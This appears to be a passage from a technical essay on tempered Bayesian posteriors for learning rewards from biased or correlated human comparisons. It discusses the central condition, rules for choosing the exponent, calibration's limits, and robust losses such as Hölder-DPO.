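$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{P(\text{choice} \mid r)}{P(\text{choice} \mid r^{\dagger})}\right)^{\bar\eta}\,\right] \le 1,$$

where $r^\dagger$ is the best-fitting reward and the average is over real choices. In other words, a worse reward must only very rarely predict a choice much better than the best-fitting one does. If the model is correct, the condition holds at $\bar\eta = 1$, because the true probabilities cancel the denominator and leave the probabilities under $r$, which add up to 1. If the model is wrong, it may hold only at smaller exponents.

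A small example of Grünwald and van Ommen's is easy to restate in terms of comparisons. A learner considers only two rewards, one predicting that 80% of people choose A over B and the other that 20% do. In reality, 60% choose A, so the first reward fits better. The condition is then

$$0.6\left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^{\bar\eta} + 0.4\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{\bar\eta} \le 1,$$

which holds for exponents up to 0.29. Under ordinary updating, each vote changes the odds by a factor of 4. At an exponent of 0.29 the factor is 1.5, which is also the factor for a learner that correctly compares a share of 60% with one of 40%. After 50 votes, there is a 6% chance that B is ahead. If B leads by four votes, ordinary updating gives odds of 256 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward, while tempering gives about 5 to 1. The tempered odds are accurate, although with even prior odds both learners favour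 the same reward.

Grünwald and van Ommen construct a second model to explain why the condition helps. For each reward $r$, they multiply the true probability of every observation by the likelihood ratio between $r$ and $r^\dagger$, raised to the exponent $\eta$. If the condition holds at $\eta$, these products sum to at most 1, and any remaining probability can go to an extra outcome that never occurs. At $r = r^\dagger$ the ratio is 1, so the new model contains the truth. Ordinary updating on this model gives the power posterior, because the factors the learner does not know are the same for every $r$ and cancel. Tempering with this exponent is therefore equivalent to ordinary updating with a correct model, in which no mixture can predict better than the truth.

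de Heide and colleagues state the resulting guarantee, which Grünwald and Mehta proved. If the condition holds at $\bar\eta$, then for any smaller exponent $\eta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d^2(r, r^{\dagger})\big] \le \frac{\eta}{\bar\eta - \eta}\;\mathbb{E}[C_n].$$

In this bound, $r$ is a random draw from the tempered posterior, and $d$ measures how much its predictions differ from those of $r^\dagger$. The term $C_n$ is the posterior's average excess log loss per observation, plus its divergence from the prior divided by $\eta n$. For models like logistic regression with $k$ coefficients, $C_n$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $(k/n)\log n$. Making the exponent $\eta$ much smaller than necessary slows learning, because the divergence term grows as $\eta$ falls.

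In the regression experiment, if the noise variance stays at its best-fitting value of 1/40, the condition holds for exponents up to $(1/40)/(1/20) = 0.5$. The noisy points have a variance of 1/20, twice the best-fitting value, so ordinary updating counts each of them about twice. SafeBayes chose exponents just below this limit. In the 2014 version, a measure of how much the learner gained by mixing models rose sharply at an exponent of 0.5.

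The guarantee covers only the best-fitting reward, which may not be the intended one. In the paper's supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen note that the best fit may not suit the task. For example, a learner that uses squared error finds the mean outcome, even if its user wants the median. Their regression does not have this problem, because its best-fitting model has exactly the right coefficients.

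### The theorem for logistic regression

Choices are closer to the setting that de Heide and colleagues studied in 2020. They considered generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression and therefore the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. They prove that the central condition holds at some positive exponent under three conditions:

1. The inputs and coefficients are bounded, so that in the choice model no probability gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.
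2. Extreme outcomes are exponentially rare.
3. Some setting of the coefficients gives the right average outcome for every input.

Choice data satisfy the condition on extreme outcomes because there are only two outcomes, and a designer can enforce the bounds by limiting the rewards. The condition on averages is harder to meet. In ordinary regression, a model can have the right average and still be wrong about the noise, as in the experiment with noiseless points. But the average of a binary label is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution, including the noise. If a reward function gives the right average for every pair, it also gives the right choice probabilities, so the choice model is not misspecified.

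The theorem therefore does not cover flipped labels or uneven attention when these errors prevent the Bradley-Terry model from fitting the data. It can cover a consistent preference for long answers, but the learner then finds the reward that includes this preference.

de Heide and colleagues suspect that the central condition often holds even when the averages are wrong. For the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, a short argument confirms this. Log loss is convex, so if the comparisons determine all the reward differences, the expected excess loss grows at least in proportion to the squared distance from the best-fitting reward. The average squared excess loss also grows at most in proportion to the squared distance. Expanding the exponential in the central condition gives a negative term of order $\eta$ from the expected excess loss and a positive term of order $\eta^2$ from its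 square. When the exponent is small enough, the negative term is larger and the condition holds.

In the three-answer example, the condition fails at an exponent of 1, where rewards that put A far above B and B far above C make its left-hand side 1.09. At an exponent of 0.5, the same rewards give 0.86. In a numerical search over other rewards, the condition held up to an exponent of about 0.8. The guarantee therefore applies to smaller exponents, even though no reward gives the right averages. But it guarantees convergence only to the best-fitting reward, which ranks B above A.

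Dropping the condition on averages would thus extend the theorem to more kinds of human error without correcting them.

### Correlated labels

The theorem does cover correlated labels, a common error in preference data, as in the earlier example with groups of five annotators. If the groups are independent, the learner can treat the number of people in a group who choose A as a single outcome between 0 and 5. The Bradley-Terry model may give the right average for this number, but the real variance is twice what the model predicts, as it was for the noisy points in the regression.

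De Heide and colleagues show that, near the best fit, the largest exponent at which the central condition holds is the variance under the model divided by the real variance. For these groups, that exponent is 0.5.

How much tempering improves the estimate depends on the prior. Suppose 20 such groups judge a fairly even pair, and the prior for the reward gap is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, which matches the actual spread of such gaps. The typical error of the posterior mean is 0.173 under ordinary updating and 0.163 with an exponent of 0.5. With a flat prior, the two estimates would be identical. The gain can be larger when a model has many coefficients and few labels for each, as in the regression.

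The variance ratio can also exceed 1. De Heide and colleagues give an example in which the model lets the probability of a 1 be anything between 0.2 and 0.8, but every observed outcome is 0. These data are more informative about the best-fitting value, 0.2, than data from a correct model would be, so the best exponent is above 1.

### A simulation with a prior that was too good

de Heide and colleagues also simulated logistic regression directly. Each data point had 25 features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. For each point they drew a separate number $Z$ from a normal distribution centred on zero, and they made the label 1 with probability $\sigma(Z)$. For about half the points, they set both $Z$ and the first feature to zero, to imitate the easy points in the regression. They then compared the log loss of ordinary updating with that of tempering at an exponent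 of 0.125. Tempering gave substantially better predictions.

This result is weak evidence for tempering on choice data because the model in the experiment is correct, although de Heide and colleagues describe it as wrong. The features contain no information about whether $Z$ is positive or negative, so the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever their values. Setting all the coefficients to zero therefore gives exactly the right probabilities.

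The prior was also centred on zero. De Heide and colleagues acknowledge that it was "too good", which they say is why even the tempered learner's predictions got slightly worse at first. The learner started from the right answer, so the first labels added only noise. The best exponent in this simulation would have been zero, which ignores the data.

A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on the prior. If each coefficient has a standard normal prior and the learner sees 100 labels, the squared-error formula from the previous section gives the following average errors for one coefficient.

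| True coefficient | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 0.125$ | $\eta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.082 | 1 |

When the true coefficient is zero, as in the simulation, tempering reduces the squared error by 38%. At 0.5 it has no advantage, and at 1 it more than doubles the error. de Heide and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a simulation with a correct model, a single feature and a true coefficient of 4: an exponent of 3 gave better predictions than an exponent of 1 because the prior was centred far from the truth.

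Shrinkage towards the prior matters in Grünwald and van Ommen's work too. When they fixed the model at 50 inputs, tempering had the same effect on the posterior mean as a tighter prior. Tempering could also beat ordinary updating even when the model was correct, if the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied. In their main experiment, though, the same prior worked well when the noise was constant, so the extra shrinkage was correcting for a real error in the likelihood, which the logistic simulation did not have.

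Two tests on real data suggest that tempering can help outside specially designed examples. De Heide and colleagues used a Bayesian lasso, a regression whose prior favours small coefficients, to predict daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and nitrogen dioxide levels in London. Tempering reduced the mean squared error by about 2% for Seattle and 5% for London. The untempered version also learned from the data how strongly to shrink the coefficients, so a badly chosen amount of shrinkage is less likely to explain the gains here. But the gains are small, and neither dataset contains human choices.

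Tempering may also help by widening the posterior. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) describes a model that infers a word's senses from the words around it. Lowering the exponent to 0.6 widened the model's posterior, so that it overlapped better with a reference posterior used as a stand-in for the truth. Lowering the exponent helped only up to a point.

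### Direct evidence from reward learning

A limited search found no experiments that apply power posteriors to biased human comparisons. The case for tempering in reward learning therefore rests on theory and on results from other kinds of data.

The closest theoretical work is by Chen and colleagues, whose tempered updates also apply to reinforcement learning from preferences. Their guarantees assume the true model is among the candidates, so they do not cover the case where the choice model is wrong. *The Missing Coefficients* applies Bayesian updating to pairwise feedback, but its temperature is part of the choice model, not an exponent on the likelihood.

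To test directly whether tempering helps, experimenters would need pairs of answers whose intended ranking they know, for instance from careful expert review. Ordinary annotators would then compare the answers under conditions that produce a known error, such as time pressure or a large difference in length. The experimenters could fit rewards at several exponents and compare the resulting rankings with the intended ones. They should also fit an ordinary posterior with a tighter prior, because if it did as well as the tempered one, shrinkage could explain the gain. They could then repeat the test with more comparisons to see whether the gain lasts. If the annotators' bias has moved the best-fitting reward, any advantage at a fixed exponent should fade as the dataset grows.

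## Choosing the exponent

A designer with one dataset and no record of the intended ranking still has to choose $\eta$. Statisticians have proposed several rules, which can give very different values on the same data because they were designed for different purposes. Some are meant to give good predictions, others are meant to give a posterior of the right width, and Miller and Dunson's is meant to limit how much the data can ever count.

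### Predicting each choice from the earlier ones

SafeBayes, the procedure behind Grünwald and van Ommen's regression results, scores each exponent by its predictions:

1. Choose a grid of exponents between 0 and 1.
2. For each exponent, compute the tempered posterior from the first $i-1$ comparisons.
3. Draw rewards from this posterior and average their log losses on comparison $i$.
4. Add up these averages over the whole dataset, and keep the exponent with the smallest total.

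In symbols,

$$\hat\eta = \arg\min_{\eta \in [0,1]} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_\eta(\cdot \mid D_{i-1})}\big[-\log P(\text{choice}_i \mid r)\big],$$

where $D_{i-1}$ stands for the first $i-1$ comparisons.

The third step computes the log loss of each reward separately, then averages the losses. Suppose half the posterior is on a reward that predicts a 90% chance of A and half on one that predicts 10%, and the person chooses A. The mixture predicts 50%, for a log loss of 0.69, but the average of the two losses is 1.20. Averaging the losses prevents a mixture of bad rewards from scoring well just because their errors cancel.

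The same step also penalises a wide posterior. With $k$ reward parameters and a concentrated posterior, the spread of the draws adds about $k/(2\eta i)$ to the expected loss on comparison $i$. Larger exponents reduce this term, so SafeBayes tends to choose an exponent near 1 unless a smaller value improves the estimate itself, as it did in the regression with noiseless points. The exponent it chooses may therefore not give the posterior an accurate width.

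### Matching the information in one comparison

Holmes and Walker start from how much a learner should expect to learn from a single observation. They measure this by the squared difference between the slopes of the log posterior and the log prior, averaged over the prior. Tempering multiplies the difference by $\eta$, so it multiplies the information gain by $\eta^2$. They choose the exponent that makes the average gain from real data equal to the average gain that ordinary updating would give if the best-fitting model were true:

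$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average gain when choices follow the best-fitting model}}{\text{average gain from the real choices}}},$$

with both gains computed at an exponent of 1. If real observations are more scattered than the model expects, they produce larger gains, and the exponent falls below 1.

This rule has a serious weakness for comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the prior on the weights is symmetric about zero, the exponent is exactly 1 for every dataset. Reversing the sign of every weight turns the gain from a vote for A into the gain from a vote for B, so the two gains are equal and the average gain does not depend on how people choose.

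Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017) point out in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* that the rule is also limited because it needs a case where the right exponent is known to be 1. A likelihood provides such a case, but an arbitrary loss does not.

### Refitting with random weights

Lyddon and colleagues instead compare the posterior with many fits of the reward. Their loss-likelihood bootstrap gives every comparison a random weight, finds the reward with the smallest weighted loss, and repeats with new weights. The fitted rewards vary more when the estimate depends heavily on a few comparisons. Their spread is a fair measure of sampling uncertainty about the best-fitting reward, even if the choice model is wrong.

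In large samples, this spread follows from two matrices. One is $V$, the average curvature of the log likelihood per comparison. The other is $\Lambda$, the variance of the score, which is the slope of one comparison's log likelihood at the best-fitting reward. The two variances are then

$$\text{refitted rewards: } \frac{V^{-1} \Lambda V^{-1}}{n}, \qquad \text{tempered posterior: } \frac{V^{-1}}{\eta\, n}.$$

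The first is the sandwich variance, an estimate of sampling variance that remains valid when the model is wrong. If the model is right, $\Lambda = V$ and the two variances are equal at $\eta = 1$. With one reward parameter, they are always equal at $\eta = V/\Lambda$.

With several parameters, one exponent usually cannot make the matrices equal. Lyddon and colleagues match a single summary of them, the trace of the inverse variance, which gives

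$$\eta = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(V \Lambda^{-1} V)}{\mathrm{tr}(V)}.$$

The designer estimates both matrices from the data at the fitted reward, so this rule needs only one fit.

A single exponent can be far from the ideal value in individual directions. In one of their examples, the loss assumes a variance of 1 in every direction, and the formula gives the average of the inverse variances. If the real variances are 0.25 and 4, the ideal exponents are 4 and 0.25, but the formula gives 2.125, which makes the posterior variance in the noisier direction 8.5 times too small. The exponent also depends on the features' units, because rescaling a feature changes how much its direction counts in the trace.

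A related method for discrete data, such as choices, matches the posterior to bootstrap results using a different measure of divergence. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) says this method may be computationally unstable because it relies on bootstrap estimates.

### Calibrating coverage

A more direct approach is to check how often the posterior's 95% regions contain their target. Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, adjust the exponent until that share is 95%:

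1. Start with a trial exponent.
2. Create many bootstrap datasets by drawing comparisons from the real dataset with replacement.
3. Compute the tempered posterior and its 95% region for each one.
4. Count how many regions contain the reward fitted to the original dataset, which stands in for the unknown best-fitting reward.
5. Lower the exponent if the share is below 95% and raise it if the share is above, using smaller and smaller steps until it settles.

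In one example, with 100 data points, 200 bootstrap datasets and 2,000 posterior draws for each, this took less than five seconds on a desktop computer. It would take far more computation with a reward model based on a large neural network, because every step needs hundreds of new posteriors. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) aims to reduce the computation by replacing the resampled datasets with continuous random weights, much like those Lyddon and colleagues use.

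### A worked case: correlated labels

The sandwich variance and coverage calibration both work well on correlated labels if the designer treats each annotator's labels as a group. Suppose 500 annotators label 20 pairs each, and the scores of any two labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1. This could happen if some annotators like long answers more than others do.

The sum of one annotator's 20 scores then has $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ times the variance it would have with independent labels. If the choice model is otherwise right, each label's score variance equals its curvature, and

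$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + 19 \times 0.1} \approx 0.34.$$

Tempering makes the 10,000 labels count as about 3,400, so posterior standard deviations are 1.7 times as large as under ordinary updating. If ordinary updating gives a 99.4% probability that one of two answers is better, tempered updating gives 93%.

Additional labels from the same annotators help less and less. If 500 annotators give 200 labels each, the resulting 100,000 labels are worth only about 4,800 independent labels, and more labels from the same people can never raise that above 5,000. Recruiting new annotators can raise it without limit.

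To get this exponent, the designer has to sum each annotator's scores before estimating $\Lambda$. The formula of Lyddon and colleagues would give a value close to 1 if applied to one label at a time, because that treats the labels as independent. A bootstrap has the same problem unless it resamples whole annotators. The estimate is also less precise with fewer annotators. The relative error of a variance estimated from $G$ similar groups is roughly $\sqrt{2/G}$, which is 6% for 500 annotators and 32% for 20.

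A single exponent is still a crude correction. If the annotators differ only in their taste for length, their scores are correlated only in directions that involve length. An exponent of 0.34 would then make the posterior needlessly wide in every other direction.

### A worked case: coarsening

Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior has an exponent of $\alpha/(\alpha + n)$, and the designer chooses $\alpha$ from a judgment about how far the recorded choices could be from clean ones. With $\alpha = 500$ and 10,000 comparisons,

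$$\eta = \frac{500}{500 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.048.$$

The data count as 476 comparisons, and no dataset can count as more than 500.

For shares near 50%, Miller and Dunson suggest $\alpha = 1/(2\varepsilon^2)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest shift in the share the designer expects from corruption. A cap of 500 therefore allows for a shift of about three percentage points. The preference for length described earlier added 0.5 to the log odds, which moves an even split by 12 points. Allowing for it would require a cap of about 33.

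In the three-answer example with nearly even choices, a cap of 500 lowers the probability that B is above A after 40,000 comparisons from 99.9999% to about 70%. The probability stays near 70% however many more comparisons are added, though B remains the favourite.

The cap applies to the whole dataset. If the 10,000 comparisons cover 1,000 different pairs, each pair counts as about half a comparison on average, so the learner must rely on the prior and on what the pairs have in common. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that the main disadvantage of their method is that the posterior can be wider than necessary, for instance when the data are cleaner than expected.

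Coarsening and the correction for correlated labels address different errors, so a designer can use both. The 10,000 correlated labels carry as much sampling information as 3,448 independent ones. Substituting 3,448 for $n$ in the formula for the effective sample size gives $1/(1/3448 + 1/500)$, or about 437 comparisons.

### How the methods performed side by side

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tests four of these rules: SafeBayes, Holmes and Walker's, Lyddon and colleagues', and Syring and Martin's. The first test uses a normal model with the right mean but the wrong variance, for which the ideal exponent is the assumed variance divided by the real one. All four rules worked when the error was mild. As it grew, coverage fell well below 95% under SafeBayes and Holmes and Walker's rule but stayed close to 95% under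 the other two.

The rules differed more in two harder tests. The first was a linear regression that assumed constant noise, although the noise's standard deviation ranged from 0.01 to 1 depending on one input. The second was a logistic regression used to estimate how much a measure such as blood pressure must improve before half of patients say the treatment worked. The real curve relating improvement to patients' answers did not have the assumed logistic shape. The table shows the average exponent and the coverage of nominal 95% regions for the most severe error in each test, with 400 data points.

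| Rule | Regression: exponent | Regression: coverage | Logistic: exponent | Logistic: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 0.78 | 84% | 0.89 | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.89 | 81% | 1.00 | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1.25 | 69% | 0.95 | 24% |
| Syring and Martin | 0.53 | 95% | 0.82 | 24% |

In the linear regression, only Syring and Martin's rule gave accurate coverage. The formula of Lyddon and colleagues did worst. With 100 data points, it chose an average exponent of 2.45 and covered the true coefficients only 38% of the time. The exponent changed the width of the posterior but hardly affected the estimates, and at each sample size all four rules had the same mean squared error to two decimal places.

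The logistic test is more relevant to comparisons because the Bradley-Terry model also assumes a logistic curve. Every rule failed the test, and coverage fell from 73–75% with 100 patients to 23–29% with 400 because the intervals narrowed around the wrong threshold. Here Wu and Martin measured coverage of the real threshold, whereas a calibration rule can at best cover the best-fitting one. The errors and interval widths they report suggest that covering the real threshold 95% of the time with 400 patients would have required an exponent of about 0.2, and larger samples would have required smaller exponents. Holmes and Walker's rule gave average exponents between 0.999 and 1.004 in every version of this test, close to the value of exactly 1 that a symmetric prior implies.

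Wu and Martin recommend Syring and Martin's rule overall, although they note that nobody has formally proved that it gives valid coverage. They also judged the four rules mainly on coverage, which this rule was designed to achieve.

### Cross-validation and predictive checks

Many machine learning practitioners would instead choose the exponent by cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Ray and colleagues show that the exponent chosen this way can be very unstable. They simulated 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes and applied five tuning methods to a linear regression, once with the right inputs and once with an important input missing.

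Leave-one-out cross-validation on squared error and SafeBayes both settled near a constant exponent. When the methods instead used a single training/test split, about half of the exponents they chose were effectively infinite, which left the prior no influence, and the rest shrank towards zero as the data grew.

This split arises because, in a large sample, the exponent affects predictions mainly by pulling the estimate slightly towards the prior. The pull improves predictions on the test data if the estimate was too far from the prior and worsens them if it was too close. About half the time it worsens them and the best exponent is infinite, so the choice depends more on luck than on any property of the model.

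Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the whole predictive distribution, gave the same mixture when the model was right. When an input was missing, its exponent shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The missing input raised the real noise variance from 1 to 2, while the model's variance stayed at 1. A very wide posterior on the coefficients can supply the missing variance, but only if $\eta n$ stays roughly constant. Cross-validation therefore improved the predictions by making the learner far too unsure of the coefficients. With comparisons, a wide posterior can similarly improve predictions by moving extreme ones towards 50%.

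Ray and colleagues used Bayesian cross-validation to choose the exponent for three models of real wage data from 28,155 men. The chosen exponent was effectively infinite for all three, including two that left out relevant terms.

Posterior predictive checks can fail more completely. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* analyses a rule that picks the smallest exponent on a grid at which the check does not reject the model. The rule fails in the known-variance case described earlier, and also in Gaussian linear models with an unknown variance and a standard uninformative prior. In the unknown-variance case, the check's p-value depends only on the exponent and the numbers of observations and coefficients. The rule's choice is therefore fixed before anyone collects data, and it is usually the smallest value on the grid.

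In simulations, 90% prediction intervals based on this choice contained 97–99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from better methods. The theorem does not cover logistic models or informative priors, so a predictive check could be sensitive to the exponent in reward learning, but a designer should confirm this before relying on the check.

### Why calibration can miss a wrong ranking

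Wu and Martin's logistic test is an example of a general limit on what calibration can detect in independent binary labels. For one comparison, let $x$ be the difference between the two options' features, $q$ the real probability that a person chooses the first option, and $p$ the fitted probability. Set $\beta = 1$, and let $y$ be 1 if the person chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. The score is $(y - p)\,x$. Averaging its square over people's real choices, and doing the same for the curvature, gives

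$$\Lambda = \mathbb{E}\big[\{q(1-q) + (q-p)^2\}\, x x^{\top}\big], \qquad V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\, x x^{\top}\big].$$

The expression in braces equals $q - 2qp + p^2$. Subtracting $p - p^2$ and factoring leaves

$$\Lambda - V = \mathbb{E}\big[(q - p)(1 - 2p)\, x x^{\top}\big].$$

Calibration lowers the exponent when the score variance $\Lambda$ exceeds the curvature $V$. An error $q - p$ contributes to $\Lambda - V$ in proportion to $1 - 2p$, which is zero when the model predicts an even split. Errors on close comparisons therefore have almost no effect on the calibrated exponent, even though a small error can most easily reverse the order of the options in those comparisons.

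The original three-answer example shows that calibration can miss large errors in the model. The fitted probabilities are off by about 13 percentage points for every pair, and the model ranks B above A although most people prefer A. With C's reward set to zero, the formula of Lyddon and colleagues gives an exponent of 1.02, and matching the sampling variance of the gap between A and B alone gives 0.99. In either case, the learner stays almost certain of the wrong order. More data would not help, because neither $\Lambda$ nor $V$ depends on the number of comparisons.

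A bound shows that this result holds beyond the example. If every fitted probability is between 25% and 75%, and none is off by more than five percentage points, then $\Lambda$ and $V$ differ by at most about 13% in any direction. The formula then gives an exponent between 0.88 and 1.15.

The calibrated exponent changes more when the model predicts near-unanimous choices. Suppose the model predicts that 95% of people choose the better answer, but only 88% do. The score variance for that pair is 0.11, more than twice the curvature of 0.048, which lowers the exponent. If 98% choose the better answer, the score variance is only 0.021, which raises the exponent. Neither change indicates which of two closely matched answers is better.

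Calibration does not detect a consistent preference for long answers. The model fits perfectly, so $q = p$ for every pair, the difference is zero, and calibration gives $\eta = 1$. Syring and Martin's rule also misses this preference, because it checks coverage of the reward fitted to the original data.

Correlated labels escape this argument because it assumes independence. Positive correlation adds variance to each annotator's total, and calibration can measure it.

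### A temperature for expert comparisons

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of calibration to real expert judgments. Researchers in materials science and condensed-matter physics chose the crystal in each pair with the flatter electronic band near the Fermi level, a feature associated with unusual magnetism and superconductivity. The training set had 3,504 votes on 2,953 pairs.

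The choice model was a Bradley-Terry model in which each recorded vote has a probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate, of being the reverse of what the expert preferred. The researchers replaced log loss with a loss that is less sensitive to odd votes, and estimated the flip rate in stages:

1. They fitted the reward and a provisional flip rate together on four-fifths of the comparisons, with an exponent of 1.
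2. They froze the reward and computed reward differences for the remaining comparisons.
3. On those comparisons, they estimated the flip rate again, together with a scale factor that plays the part of the rationality coefficient.
4. They set the exponent so that the posterior variance of the flip rate matched its sandwich variance.
5. They computed the posterior for the flip rate, averaging over the scale factor.

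They repeated this until they had held out every comparison once. The estimated flip rate was 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%.

The method was tested on 2,714 pairs labelled by numerical score, with a known share of the labels reversed. With 5%, 10% and 20% reversed, the estimates were 3.5%, 9.5% and 27.8%, and all three intervals contained the true rate. With none reversed, the estimate was 1.6%, partly because the method allows only positive rates.

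This is good evidence that the method can estimate how often labels are reversed at random. But the exponent calibrated only the flip rate. The reward stayed fixed during the last three stages, so the interval does not account for uncertainty about which crystals are better. Okabe and colleagues also treat the comparisons as independent, and acknowledge that the interval leaves out correlation between comparisons that share a crystal. If that correlation is positive, the true uncertainty is larger.

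The flip rate also cannot be used to detect a bias that the experts share. About 21% of the votes collected with the training set disagreed with the numerical score, roughly four times the estimated flip rate. When ten experts judged the same 200 pairs, they agreed with one another against the score more often than independent mistakes would explain, even after a correction for difficulty. Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts apply a common standard that the score misses, which is plausible. But a shared habit of misreading the diagrams would produce the same pattern, and the fitted reward would include either one.

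### Setting the exponent with trusted judgments

To choose an exponent that allows for bias, the designer needs information from outside the biased comparisons. Coarsening uses the designer's guess about the size of the corruption, though a method from Lee and colleagues could get the information from data.

One method for choosing the exponent $\eta$ splits the data into a training set and a held-out set, and computes a tempered posterior from the training set for each candidate exponent. It then scores each candidate on the held-out set. If the goal is prediction, the score is the product of the probabilities that the posterior gives to each held-out observation separately. If the goal is estimation, the score is the probability that the posterior gives to all the held-out observations jointly. Combining either score with a prior on $\eta$ gives a posterior over exponents. Scoring on held-out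 data avoids inferring the exponent from the same data that it tempers.

Once the training set is large, separate predictions barely depend on the exponent, but the joint probability can still help choose it. With many held-out observations, the joint probability favours the exponent whose posterior has the highest density at the reward that best fits those observations. For a single reward gap and a nearly flat prior, this exponent makes the posterior variance equal to the squared distance between the training and held-out estimates.

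Lee and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same source. If the same crowd supplies both, that distance reflects only sampling error, and the method, like the others, cannot detect the crowd's bias. Suppose instead that many careful experts supply the held-out judgments, and that the crowd's preference for length makes its estimate 0.5 too high. The posterior variance for a fairly even pair is about $4/(\eta n)$. Setting it equal to $0.5^2$ gives $\eta n = 16$, the same effective number of comparisons as in the earlier example of a biased crowd and a small group of experts.

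The designer could use the experts' answers directly for the pairs they have judged. The exponent is more useful for the many pairs the experts have not judged, where it keeps the learner's confidence consistent with the errors the crowd made on the judged pairs. This works only if the crowd's bias is about as large on the unjudged pairs as on the judged ones.

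## Changing the loss or weighting comparisons one by one

An exponent chosen with the help of expert judgments still discounts every crowd comparison by the same factor, so it cannot change which reward fits the crowd's choices best. Giving different comparisons different weights can. Suppose a share $q$ of people choose A over B, and the learner multiplies the log loss of each vote for A by $w_A$ and of each vote for B by $w_B$. For that pair, the best fit then matches the reweighted share

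$$\tilde q = \frac{w_A\, q}{w_A\, q + w_B\,(1-q)}.$$

If a bias leads 75% of people to choose B, and votes for B count a fifth as much as votes for A, the reweighted share for A is 62.5%, which puts A ahead. If votes for A and B are down-weighted equally, the share for A stays at 25%, and the pair has less influence only when the learner has to compromise between pairs.

The learner can give less weight to labels that the fitted reward makes improbable, or it can set the weights from a separate judgment about each comparison.

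### Losses that discount surprising labels

Robust losses take the first approach. Two common ones come from the density power divergence and the γ-divergence, which statisticians use in place of the Kullback-Leibler divergence when they expect bad data. If $p$ is the probability that the choice model gives to the recorded choice, the losses for one comparison are

$$\ell_{\text{power}} = -\Big(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)p^{\gamma} + p^{1+\gamma} + (1-p)^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \ell_{\gamma} = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\left[\frac{p}{\big(p^{1+\gamma} + (1-p)^{1+\gamma}\big)^{1/(1+\gamma)}}\right]^{\gamma}.$$

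Apart from a constant, both approach log loss as $\gamma$ goes to zero. Larger values discount surprising labels more.

The slope of a loss with respect to the reward gap measures how hard a label pulls the gap towards the recorded choice. Under log loss the pull is $1-p$, so the most surprising labels pull hardest. Under robust losses, the pull falls back to zero as labels become very surprising. The next table shows the pull at $\gamma = 1$, relative to a label with a predicted probability of 50%.

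| Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Log loss | Density power | γ-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

For a pair that many people have judged, the pulls of the votes for A and B add up to $w(p)\,(q - p)$, where $p$ is now the predicted probability of choosing A. The weight $w(p)$ is constant under log loss, while under the robust losses it is largest when the model predicts an even split. The total is zero at $p = q$ under all three losses, so if some reward matches all the observed shares, fitting with any of the three losses selects that reward. A robust loss therefore gives the same wrong ranking as log loss in the earlier four-answer example with flipped labels.

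The losses disagree only when no reward matches all the shares, as in the original three-answer example. There, B leads A by 0.13 under log loss and by 0.03 under the density power loss with $\gamma = 1$. Under the γ-divergence with $\gamma = 1$, A leads B by 0.07, which is the right order. The robust losses give more weight to the nearly even A–B pair, where most people prefer A, than to the other two pairs. If the majority had been wrong about A and B, the same weighting would have strengthened the error.

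### Hölder-DPO

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies these losses to language models most directly. It starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model, and minimises the usual Bradley-Terry log loss. The paper's method, Hölder-DPO, replaces log loss with a density power loss.

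Their theorem concerns the influence function, which measures how fast the fitted parameters change as the share of flipped labels rises from zero. A flipped label's influence is proportional to its ordinary gradient under log loss, and to that gradient times $p^\gamma$ under the Hölder loss, where $p$ is the label's predicted probability. At $\gamma = 2$, a flipped label with a predicted probability of 1% has its gradient multiplied by 0.0001. If the gradients of the language model's log probabilities are bounded and change smoothly, the influence under the Hölder loss goes to zero as $p$ does. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that ordinary DPO and four common variants lack this property.

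The influence function describes the effect of flipping a vanishingly small share of labels. The analysis of larger shares assumes that fewer than half the labels are flipped, that the model can represent the clean choices exactly, and that flipped labels are very improbable under the true reward. The last assumption fails for close comparisons. If 55% of people would choose A, a flipped label for B is indistinguishable from an honest vote for B.

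In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculate how accurately a flip can be detected from one label. If the learner knows the true reward gap $\Delta$ and a flip has probability 1/2, the lowest possible error rate is $1/(1 + e^{|\Delta|})$, which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. To find every flip among $n$ comparisons, every gap must be at least about $\log n$, which is 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons.

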